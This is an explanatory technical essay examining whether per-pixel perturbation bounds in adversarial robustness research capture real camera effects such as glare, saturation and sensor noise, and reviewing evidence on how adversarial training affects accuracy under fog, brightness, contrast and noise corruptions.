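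Glare is caused by stray light inside the camera. In *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging*, Talvala, Adams and colleagues divide it into two parts. Veiling glare is a diffuse haze from scattering in the glass and from reflections off the lenses, the barrel and the sensor. Lens flare consists of sharper artefacts, such as streaks and ghost images of the aperture. A point of light should reach a single pixel, but some of its light reaches all the others. They therefore write the recorded image as r = Ls, where s is the image from an ideal lens and the matrix L gives the share of each pixel's light that ends up at every other pixel. A pixel's new value depends on the whole scene, including lights outside the frame. Far from bright objects, the stray light adds up to a smooth veil.

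In the simplest model, the veil adds a constant to every stored pixel value. A veil of 0.1 raises every pixel below 0.9 by about 25 grey levels, three times the 8/255 bound. This is a change of 100 percent for a pixel at 0.1 and 12.5 percent for one at 0.8, so both exceed a relative bound of 10 percent. *Lost in Fog* instead imitates sun glare by multiplying by 1.6, which leaves black pixels unchanged.

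In a real camera, the veiling light mixes with the light from the scene before encoding. A black pixel reaches a stored value of 0.1 when the veil is 0.1^2.2 = 0.63 percent as bright as white, which is within the range that laboratories measure. The ISO standard *Optics and Optical Instruments* (1994) defines a veiling glare index, which McCann and Rizzi describe as the fraction of light from a very large white surround that scatters into a small black spot at the centre. They give 1 to 10 percent for commercial lenses. Imatest measured 0.29 to 0.63 percent for five lenses on a Canon camera. Koren measured 0.19 percent for one of the same lens models on a Sony camera, and 0.13 percent for a consumer-grade zoom lens. Different methods may explain part of the gap between these measurements and the 1 to 10 percent range, because the ISO test surrounds the lens with light from outside the frame,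 which Imatest says sometimes gives higher readings.

The table shows what these amounts do to the stored values, for a pure power law and a fixed exposure.

| Veil, as a share of white | Black pixel | Pixel at 0.1 | Pixel at 0.5 | Pixel at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | +15 levels | +3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.63 percent | +25 | +9 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 percent | +31 | +14 | +3 | +2 |
| 10 percent | +90 | +67 | +24 | +15 |

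Encoding concentrates the change in the dark pixels, as it does with the airlight in fog. The pixel at 0.1 exceeds the 10 percent bound in every row, with increases from 13 to 261 percent, while the pixel at 0.8 never does. The values in the black column are the least certain because, as Imatest points out, the common sRGB encoding is linear in deep shadows. Under that encoding, a veil of 0.2 percent raises a black pixel by only 7 levels, so the veil from a very good lens can stay inside the 8/255 ball.

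These percentages are for frames full of white. An ordinary scene has less bright area and a weaker veil, but at night the lamps are much brighter than anything around them. In *ISETHDR*, a simulation of driving scenes and cameras, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) made headlamps and streetlights up to 100,000 times as bright as nearby dark regions. Talvala and colleagues found from simulations that a Canon 20D can record only nine stops when a bright source fills half the view, which implies a veil of about 1/512 of the source's brightness. According to *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement*, the share of light that scatters doesn't depend on the light's intensity, so this figure can be scaled to a night scene. At a ratio of 100,000 to 1, lamps that fill 0.1 percent of the frame would add 39 percent to the light from the dark regions and raise their stored values by 16 percent. Lamps that fill 1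 percent of the frame would double those values.

McCann and Rizzi isolated the effect by photographing a target with 40 illuminated patches, the brightest 18,619 times as bright as the darkest, always with a 16-second exposure. With only the ten darkest patches uncovered, the stored values ran from 37 to 201. When they uncovered the other 30, the darkest patch rose from 37 to 98, although its own light hadn't changed. When they also uncovered the white surround, every pixel went to the camera's maximum of 242. This is an extreme case, because they had chosen the exposure for the darkest patches. A milder version occurs when a camera is set for a dark road and a car approaches with its headlights on.

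### Flare and saturation

Saturation turns a pixel white whatever its previous value. A pixel that goes from 0.3 to 1 changes by about 178 grey levels, or 233 percent of its original value. An absolute bound would have to be 0.7 to contain that image, and no useful classifier can be robust to perturbations that large.

Even a good lens can produce such changes. To form a ghost image, light has to reflect from at least two lens surfaces, and modern coatings reflect less than 1 percent at each. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate that the ghost from one pair of surfaces is typically less than a ten-thousandth as bright as the source. But if the source is 100,000 times brighter than the road beside it, that limit still allows a ghost ten times as bright as the road. Most ghosts are weaker because they are out of focus and spread over a larger area, but many pairs of surfaces can produce them.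 Imatest counts 45 pairs for a lens with five separate components and 276 for one with twelve.

The aperture, dust and scratches also scatter light and produce streaks around lamps. Liu and colleagues compared a simulated camera with a real Google Pixel 4a at night, using exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a range of three stops. Longer exposures improved the dark parts of the picture and made a cyclist in the real scene and a motorcyclist in the simulated one easier to see. But at the longest exposure, flare from headlights behind the riders spread and hid a large part of both.

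### When the object can no longer be seen

The size of a change doesn't determine how much information it destroys. A deep shadow can darken pixels by 100 levels and still preserve the pattern they form, up to rounding and noise, while a much smaller change can erase an object. If a coat at 0.50 stands in front of a wall at 0.55, raising the coat's pixel values by 0.025 and lowering the wall's by the same amount makes them identical, and both changes are within 8/255.

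A saturated sensor stores all amounts of light above its limit as the same value, so no later calculation can recover the differences between them. A strong veil causes a similar loss through rounding. In an example from Talvala and colleagues, glare is 15 times as strong as the true light at a pixel, which leaves an 8-bit sensor only 4 bits, or 16 levels, to record the scene. At worst, the scene's own light is smaller than one rounding step.

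Effective remedies for saturation act before or during capture. *A DMD-Based Adaptive Modulation Method for High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) describes saturation as irreversible and controls the light optically, region by region, before the sensor records it. Liu and colleagues simulated pixels with a second photodetector 100 times less sensitive than the first. The second detector kept the contrast in a tunnel opening where the first had saturated. Whether sunlight destroys the information in an image can therefore depend on the camera.

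When glare hides an object, local robustness can be the wrong requirement. Suppose glare turns two clear images of the same road, one with a cyclist and one without, into the same picture. Any answer the network gives for that picture is wrong in at least one case. Training can't fix this, because the corrupted picture doesn't show whether the cyclist is there. A driving system should then report that its view is obscured, slow down or rely on another sensor.

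According to *Lost in Fog*, a moderate increase in a driving model's error under degraded input may partly reflect appropriate caution. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for the severity at which a detector first fails, so that operators know when to restrict or disengage the system. They test darkness, brightness, flare and shadow as separate conditions, along with fog, rain and snow. They argue that robustness to adversarial examples can't be used to set this limit, because such examples typically don't represent these conditions. In their experiment, the Faster R-CNN detector first failed at 71.9 percent of the maximum severity on average, and two YOLO detectors at about 43 percent.

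Su, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Safety Improvement via Optimizing Light Environment in Highway Tunnels*, describe how a sudden change of light at a tunnel's entrance or exit can briefly blind human drivers. Drivers most commonly react by changing speed, which makes vehicles' speeds differ more, and accident rates rise with those differences.

A system that uses earlier frames could also keep its last detection of the cyclist through the glare, if it detected the cyclist before the glare began. In the simulated tunnel exit, the exposure recovers about 0.4 seconds after the frame with 35 percent of its pixels saturated. Keeping a detection for that long may be reasonable at 4.25 metres per second, when the vehicle covers 1.7 metres, but at 100 kilometres per hour it would cover 11 metres.

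## Does sensor noise stay within a per-pixel bound?

Fog, shadow and glare change neighbouring pixels together, so they produce only a tiny fraction of the perturbations that a per-pixel bound allows. Sensor noise matches the bounded model more closely, because each pixel's error at the sensor is roughly independent of its neighbours' errors. But random noise has no fixed maximum, so it stays within a bound only with some probability, which depends on the strength of the noise and the number of pixels.

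### Where the noise comes from

A sensor pixel counts the electrons that light frees in it. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so two identical exposures give slightly different counts, a variation called shot noise. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their standard deviation is the square root of their mean. For a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average, the standard deviation is 100 electrons, or 1 percent, while for one that averages 100 electrons it is 10, or 10 percent.

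The electronics that read out the charge add an error that doesn't depend on the light. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, treats this read noise as Gaussian. It also includes a small error from rounding to whole numbers. The variances of independent errors add up, so a raw pixel with the true value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, has

variance = a·x + b

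The term a·x is the shot noise, and b covers all other noise. If N electrons make a pixel white, then a is 1/N. A higher ISO setting amplifies a weaker signal, so fewer electrons make a pixel white and a rises. Recent work on noise removal, such as *RPG-VST* (2026), still uses this formula, with separate values of a and b for each colour.

*A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* (Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown, 2018) gives figures for an LG G4 phone. At ISO 100, a setting for bright light, a is 0.000401 and b is 0.000003. At ISO 800, for dimmer scenes, a is 0.00298 and b is 0.00004. White therefore corresponds to about 2,500 electrons at ISO 100 and 340 at ISO 800. *Natural Steganography* (2016) measured much less noise in a Leica Monochrome camera, with a = 0.0000836 and b = 0.00000111 at ISO 1000.

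These figures describe raw data, in which values are proportional to light. The table shows them converted to stored values with the same power law as before (exponent 1/2.2). Each entry is one standard deviation, in grey levels and as a share of the pixel's value.

| Stored value | Leica, ISO 1000 | LG G4, ISO 100 | LG G4, ISO 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 levels (9%) | 4.3 levels (17%) | 14 levels (55%) |
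| 0.5 | 1.2 levels (0.9%) | 2.5 levels (2%) | 7 levels (5%) |
| 0.8 | 1.1 levels (0.5%) | 2.4 levels (1.2%) | 6.5 levels (3%) |

In raw data, dark pixels have less noise than bright ones in absolute terms, but more in proportion to their value. The encoding stretches dark tones, so dark pixels in the stored image have more noise by both measures. The 55 percent figure is rough because the conversion is accurate only for small errors. Real cameras also adjust colours and remove noise, and *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) warns that raw noise parameters don't hold for the finished image.

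A relative bound allows dark pixels the least change, but they have the most noise relative to their brightness. Even at ISO 100, more than half of the phone's pixels at a brightness of 0.1 break a 10 percent bound, while those at 0.8 almost never do. According to EMVA's formulas, halving the light multiplies the relative noise by about 1.4 where shot noise dominates, and by 2 where read noise does. The formulas become less reliable in extremely low light, where *A Physics Based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low Light Raw Denoising* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2020) found that the electronics have a significant effect that the usual model largely misses.

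Some errors stay the same from frame to frame because each pixel has a slightly different offset in the dark and a slightly different sensitivity to light. The difference in sensitivity multiplies each pixel's value by its own constant factor, which is the kind of change that a relative bound with independent pixels describes. Bhatt (2025), in *SNIC*, calibrated an iPhone and two Sony cameras and confirmed an earlier finding that this fixed pattern isn't a relevant component of the noise in modern sensors. EMVA notes, however, that such sensors may still show differences between whole rows or columns.

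Defective pixels are rarer but can change much more. Abdelhamed and colleagues found that 0.05 to 1.86 percent of pixels were defective in the five phones they used. They averaged 500 frames taken in darkness and flagged every pixel outside a 99.9 percent range, so some flagged pixels may deviate only slightly. Others were stuck at full brightness. One such pixel in a dark part of the scene is wrong by almost the full brightness range, which puts the image outside any usable ball. A camera can hide known defects by interpolating from neighbouring pixels.

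### How many noisy images fit in the ball?

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 values. If each value has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/255, and the bound is 8/255, a value breaks the bound when its noise exceeds four standard deviations. This happens to about 6 values in 100,000, or about ten per image on average.

| σ, in grey levels | Average number of values beyond 8 levels | Share of noisy images inside the ball |
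|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000002 | practically all |
| 1.5 | 0.015 | 99% |
| 1.75 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4 | 6,800 | none |
| 10 | 64,000 (42% of all values) | none |

Nearly all of the change in the share of images that fit within the bound occurs between σ = 1.5 and 2 grey levels. Rounding shifts this range slightly, because a value has to move by more than 8.5 levels before the camera stores it as a change of 9. With rounding, about 4 percent of the images fit at σ = 2/255. The Leica and the phone at ISO 100 both have roughly this much noise, so small differences in the camera or the light can decide whether an image fits. The darkest areas have the most effect on whether it does. If 15,000 of the Leica's pixels have the value 0.1, about ten of them break the bound.

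The result also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at σ = 2/255 about 82 percent of noisy copies stay within the 8/255 bound. A colour video frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million values, and at the same noise level about 390 of them exceed the bound. A claim that noise of a given strength "fits within 8/255" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of pixels.

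Shrinking a photograph can greatly reduce its noise. If software reduces a 3,000 × 3,000 pixel image to 224 × 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 180 old ones, and independent noise falls by a factor of 13. Even noise of 14 levels would then fall to about 1, which is within the bound. This is the best case for the ball as a model of noise. Systems that keep the full resolution to find distant objects don't get this reduction, nor does software that shrinks an image by skipping pixels.

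Measurements of real photographs are less favourable to the bound. Abdelhamed and colleagues compared noisy phone images with nearly noise-free versions of the same scenes, made by combining many frames. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 36.70 decibels for raw images, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 4 grey levels, and 19.71 decibels after conversion to finished colours, which corresponds to about 26. Many of these images were taken in dim light, but an older set taken mostly in normal light has a ratio of 29.98 decibels after conversion, or about 8 levels. As with the foggy street scenes, errors of this average size put typical images from either set outside the 8/255 ball before any noise removal.

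A per-pixel bound on random noise can hold only with some probability. The limit that contains all 150,528 values in 99 percent of noisy images is 5.4σ, which is about 11/255 at σ = 2/255 and 54/255 at σ = 10/255. A certificate for a ball of that size covers 99 percent of the noisy copies. Choosing this limit requires knowing σ, however, and *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) notes that σ is usually unknown for video from outside the laboratory.

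The important question for sensor noise is how often it changes the network's answer, and we can measure this with little computation and without assuming a per-pixel bound. If a network correctly classifies all 10,000 random noisy copies of an image, its error rate on such copies is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence.

### Random noise and the worst direction

Sensor noise can change a few values in an image by more than the limit, so the per-pixel bound leaves out some noisy images. The bound also includes patterns that random noise would almost never produce. This makes verification too strict a test for noise, because a verifier looks for the worst combination of changes within the bound.

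For the three-pixel toy classifier, the worst perturbation in the ball with ε = 0.07 changes the answer. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 pushes some pixels one way and some the other, and changes the answer in only 5 percent of cases (ignoring the limits on pixel values at 0 and 1).

The gap between the worst pattern in the ball and typical noise widens as the number of pixels grows. If a classifier adds and subtracts n values with equal weight, the worst pattern changes the sum by nε. Independent noise with a standard deviation of ε changes it by about √n·ε, because most of the errors cancel out. For 150,528 values, the worst pattern has about 388 times the effect of typical noise. The runway classifier paper calls the ball "noise", but a counterexample inside it gives almost no information about how often sensor noise causes errors.

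Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how the two are related. They measured distance in the Euclidean way, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose that near an image, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. Solving for the distance gives

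d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. Typical noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of σ√n, or about 39. So the network can classify 99 percent of noisy images correctly at that distance and still have an error about 170 times closer. Ford and colleagues give a CIFAR-10 example in which typical noise has a length of 5.54 and the nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

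The per-pixel bound that contains this error depends on how the classifier weights the values. If it weights them equally, the shortest route to the decision boundary changes each value by 0.23/388 = 0.0006, or about a seventh of a grey level. If it uses only one value, that value has to change by 0.23, or 59 levels. With equal weights, a verifier could show that the classifier is not robust to changes of a fraction of a grey level, even though it is right on 99 percent of images with noise of 25 levels.

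A certificate for a small per-pixel bound also does not guarantee robustness to strong noise. Suppose a classifier uses only one input value and is certified for changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031. Its decision boundary may lie just beyond that distance, in which case noise with σ = 0.1 would push the input across it 38 percent of the time.

### Do real networks follow the formula?

The boundaries of neural networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1 percent of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's predictions for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search can miss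 the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. It also looked no farther than a distance of 1.

One example shows that the formula can roughly predict the distance to one wrong answer while another wrong answer is much closer. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1 percent of noisy copies. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an image classified as "indri" (a lemur) at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would turn 38 percent of the noisy copies into errors.

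The paper also uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a network is wrong on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ less than half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The five networks Ford and colleagues examined came close to this limit, so they couldn't have become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. However, the inequality applies to the noisy copies, while a certificate is usually for the clean image. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes several other theories that use the same inequality to derive adversarial examples from ordinary errors.

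These results support using the ball to predict accuracy under noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under simulated shot noise from 59.3 to 82.8 percent. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that had only made errors harder for the attack to find. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so a quick test with random noise could have exposed them.

The results don't show that the per-pixel bound covers sensor noise. In the example with σ = 0.1, three quarters of all values change by more than 8/255, so the noisy images are far outside the bound. The link between adversarial training and robustness to noise may also be specific to noise, because the same adversarially trained network was less accurate than an ordinary one in simulated fog (72.7 percent against 90.4).

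Robustness to small per-pixel changes may not extend even to noise. An adversarially trained network for MNIST's handwritten digits resisted such changes but classified only 78.2 percent of images correctly in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn every pixel black or white at a threshold. This cancels small changes, but strong noise pushes many pixels across the threshold. Robustness within a bound can therefore come from a strategy that works only for changes of that size.

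Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, later found a related effect on an artificial task with a known correct boundary. Adversarial errors fell by 90 percent when the attack could use only realistic images, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. This supports a link between the two kinds of robustness but doesn't test the formula.

### How cameras make noise correlated

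The calculations above assume that every value is independent. EMVA makes the same assumption for raw data and excludes cameras that fill in colours, remove noise or sharpen edges, because each of these steps mixes neighbouring pixels.

Most colour sensors have a filter over each pixel that lets through only red, green or blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicking. Two thirds of the values in a full-resolution colour image are therefore estimates, and one pixel's noise spreads to several of them. Averaging also makes these estimates less noisy than the measured values. If each estimate is the average of two or four neighbours, practically only the 50,176 measured values of a 224 × 224 image can exceed the 8/255 bound at σ = 2/255. With rounding included, about one value per image exceeds it on average, and a third of the images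 stay within it. At σ = 3/255, about 230 measured values per image exceed the bound, so practically no image stays within it.

Noise removal makes the errors smaller but also more dependent on the scene. Of 13 methods that Abdelhamed and colleagues compared, the best was BM3D, which combines similar patches of an image. Applied to the raw data, it reduced the error in the finished images from about 26 grey levels to 7. The average image would still be outside the ball unless nearly all its errors were close to 7 levels, which is very unlikely. The remaining errors include lost texture as well as leftover noise, so they depend on the picture's content. Some phones start removing noise before they save the raw file. Bhatt photographed a blank surface and textured scenes with an iPhone at the same ISO and exposure time, and the noise differed between them. For such a phone, a pixel's value alone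 doesn't determine its noise.

JPEG compression stores an image in small blocks and discards fine detail, which turns independent noise into patterns that extend over several pixels. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with Gaussian noise, and it classified 57 percent of images correctly at the strongest noise level in a standard test. When the same images were compressed, its accuracy fell to 10 percent, although people can hardly see the difference. Averaged over all five noise levels, compression reduced this network's accuracy from 67.5 to 40.3 percent, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 40.3 to 36.6 percent. Much of the network's gain from training on noise therefore applied only to noise that was independent from pixel to pixel.

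## Does training within a per-pixel bound protect against fog, brightness changes and noise?

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made a network more accurate in noise but less accurate in simulated fog. Between 2019 and 2021, other groups tested adversarial training on a shared set of corruptions. Some concluded that it makes networks worse at recognising corrupted images and others that it makes them better, but they disagree mainly about the average over many corruptions. Wherever they reported accuracy in fog separately, adversarial training lowered it.

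### The common-corruptions benchmark

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent dataset for CIFAR-10. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test measures how well a network performs on corruptions it wasn't trained on.

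Software generates all of these corruptions. For Gaussian noise, it adds an independent random number to each pixel value. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38 on ImageNet, or 20 to 97 grey levels. The brightness corruption represents changes in daylight. Fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which draws a random cloud texture by filling in a grid at finer and finer scales. Each photograph gets its own cloud, but the cloud doesn't depend on how far away things are, and it may or may not resemble real fog.

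Most of these corruptions take an image well outside the usual 8/255 ball. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports the average Euclidean distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Converted to root-mean-square changes, these distances range from 13 grey levels at the lowest severity to 47 at the highest for fog, 10 to 60 for brightness, 13 to 44 for contrast and 10 to 25 for Gaussian noise. In 69 of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, the average is above 8 levels, so a typical image lies outside the ball and any benefit from training inside it has to extend beyond it.

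### Losses on ImageNet, gains on CIFAR-10

Rusak and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks that other researchers had adversarially trained within an absolute bound, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same size. The two were a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, standard image classifiers with 50 and 152 layers. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also had an extra layer for removing noise. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over the five severities.

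| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

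Both networks lost about 10 points on average, and fog and contrast account for roughly half of that. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also less accurate on clean images, at 60.5 percent compared with 75.2. This general loss could explain the 17 points it lost under changed brightness, but hardly the 40 it lost in fog. The training also didn't help with Gaussian noise, the corruption that a per-pixel bound most plausibly models.

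Kireev and colleagues objected that earlier studies, including this one, had used published networks without adjusting the bound. Those networks were built to resist attacks, and a bound that suits attacks may not suit corruptions. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several absolute bounds. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of about 74.6 percent on the 15 corruptions. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave 73.8 percent, but at 1/255 it gave 82.7 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points.

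The better bound covers even fewer of the corrupted images than the usual one. At 1/255, no pixel may change by more than one grey level, while the mildest corruption in CIFAR-10-C, slight defocus, has an average root-mean-square change of about 2 grey levels. The most useful ball to train in therefore contained almost none of the corrupted images, which is clear evidence that a bound can have predictive value without covering the corruptions.

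### Why the averages disagree

The size of the bound explains a good part of the conflict. Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gained 8 points or lost slightly, depending on the bound. But the bound can't be the whole explanation, because a larger network gained even with a wide one. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports 81.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for an adversarially trained Wide ResNet, against 77.3 percent for an ordinary one. Its results for the adversarially trained network almost match those of Ford and colleagues, who used a bound of 8/255.

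The benefit also depends on the dataset. Kireev and colleagues repeated their search for the best bound on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes and full-size photographs. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5 to 47.7 percent. When they trained a related method three times on CIFAR-10 with different random starting points, the results varied by about 0.2 points, so I would not read a gain of that size as an improvement. A well-chosen bound seems to avoid the large losses on ImageNet without bringing the gains seen on CIFAR-10.

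Averaging across corruption types hides the rest of the disagreement, so the next table shows Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for each type. Their published breakdown is for a bound on Euclidean distance. A radius of 0.1 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about half a grey level, or a single value to change by 25.

| Radius used in training | 0 (ordinary) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
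|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy in fog and at altered contrast falls with each increase in radius, starting with the smallest. Average accuracy over all 15 types still rises by almost 9 points at a radius of 0.1, but about two thirds of that gain comes from the three noise types. The average gain over the other 12 is less than 4 points. The ImageNet-100 results are also averages over all 15 types, so a similar loss in fog could go unnoticed.

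Whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on how the errors are averaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error divides a network's error on each corruption by a reference network's error before averaging. Yin and colleagues used their ordinary network as the reference. Their adversarially trained network was almost 4 points better in average accuracy, but its mean corruption error was 8 percent worse. In fog, the ordinary network's error was only 10 percent, so the adversarially trained network's 27 percent gave a ratio of 2.7. In shot noise, the error fell from 32 to 17 percent, a ratio of 0.53. Which network is better for a developer therefore depends on whether they expect fog or noise.

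Ranking networks by their robustness within the bound can also give the wrong order for other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues attacked three ResNet-50 networks within a per-pixel bound of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. The adversarially trained network stayed correct on 58.5 percent of images, compared with 28.1 percent for one trained with random Gaussian noise and 18.1 percent for an ordinary one. But on the 12 corruptions other than noise, the adversarially trained network was the least accurate, at 32.0 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for the ordinary network and 47.1 percent for the noise-trained one.

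### Coarse and fine detail

Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in image frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as from a bright sky to dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as grain, texture and sharp edges. Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to a photograph it is mostly a high-frequency change. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency.

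They hypothesized that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both make a network rely on coarse structure rather than fine detail. Such a network should handle noise well but perform badly when the coarse structure is disturbed. To test this, they added wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images one at a time, all of the same overall strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest.

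The pattern was the same for random noise limited to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise was only in the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better with high-frequency noise.

A further experiment left out both kinds of training and filtered the images instead. If the hypothesis is right, a network that never receives fine detail should show the same strengths and weaknesses as an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 it largely did. Its accuracy rose from 67.7 to 74.5 percent in shot noise and from 56.8 to 87.7 behind frosted glass, but fell from 90.0 to 81.9 in fog and from 82.3 to 69.2 under altered contrast. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes the coarsest structure. Accuracy in fog rose from 57.2 to 64.6 percent, while accuracy in Gaussian noise fell from 44.9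 to 39.8. (These ImageNet figures aren't directly comparable with Rusak and colleagues', who used the benchmark's JPEG-compressed files.)

Brightness fits this account poorly. Brightening a whole image by a constant amount is the lowest-frequency change possible, yet the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.1 percent of brightened images correctly, compared with 87.3 percent of clean images and 72.6 percent of foggy ones. Kireev and colleagues likewise note that fog and brightness changes move CIFAR-10 images by similar distances but reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

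One possible reason is that brightening mostly preserves the differences between pixels, whereas fog and low contrast shrink them. Within a bound of 8/255, an attack can create or erase a difference of 16 grey levels between two neighbouring pixels, so adversarial training teaches a network not to depend on differences that small. If an object's outline differs from its background by 40 levels on a clear day, it differs by only 16 in fog with a transmission of 0.4, and the network has learned not to depend on it. This would explain why accuracy in fog keeps falling as the bound grows, though the experiments described here don't test it directly.

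### Training on noise that resembles fog

If fog is a low-frequency change, training on low-frequency noise might protect against it. Yin and colleagues tried this with what they call fog noise. They measured how strongly the benchmark's fog typically changes each wave pattern in an image. They then built random noise with every pattern at its measured strength and added it to the training images.

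Training on it made the network worse in fog at every severity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.06 | 94.84 | 93.95 | 90.72 | 74.29 |
| Training with fog noise | 90.90 | 87.26 | 81.20 | 71.75 | 46.26 |

The gap grows from 5 points at the lowest severity to 28 at the highest. Lower accuracy on clean images might explain the 5-point gap, but not most of the 28-point gap. The training did make the network more robust to individual low-frequency patterns, as intended, but that robustness didn't carry over to fog.

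Yin and colleagues suspect that the cause is an asymmetry in natural images, whose content is mostly at low frequencies. A network that learns to ignore low frequencies therefore loses much more of the information it needs to recognise anything than one that ignores high frequencies.

The scattering model suggests another explanation. It gives the change in each pixel as (1 − t)(A − x), which is the sum of added light, (1 − t)A, and a faint negative of the scene, −(1 − t)x, that cancels some of the scene's contrast. Measuring the strength of each frequency captures how strong this negative is, but not that it lines up with the scene. Random noise of the same strength is as likely to darken a shadow as to lighten it, so a network trained on such noise learns to ignore random blotches rather than to handle the loss of contrast that fog causes.

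Either way, the result is evidence against trying to repair the additive model by giving the perturbation the right size and smoothness while keeping it independent of the scene. It doesn't show that every additive approach must fail, because the training used random noise rather than the worst case within a set, and the published comparison covers only one type of fog on small images.

### Training methods that do less harm in fog

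Training can make a network more robust to noise with almost no loss of accuracy in fog. AdvProp, which Kireev and colleagues included in their comparison, trains on both clean images and adversarial images from within an absolute bound. It gives each kind its own normalisation layers, the parts of a network that rescale its internal signals, and uses only the layers for clean images when the network is tested. On CIFAR-10-C it raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 47.1 to 77.0 percent. Accuracy in fog was almost unchanged, at 88.2 percent compared with 88.5, but accuracy under altered contrast fell by 8 points.

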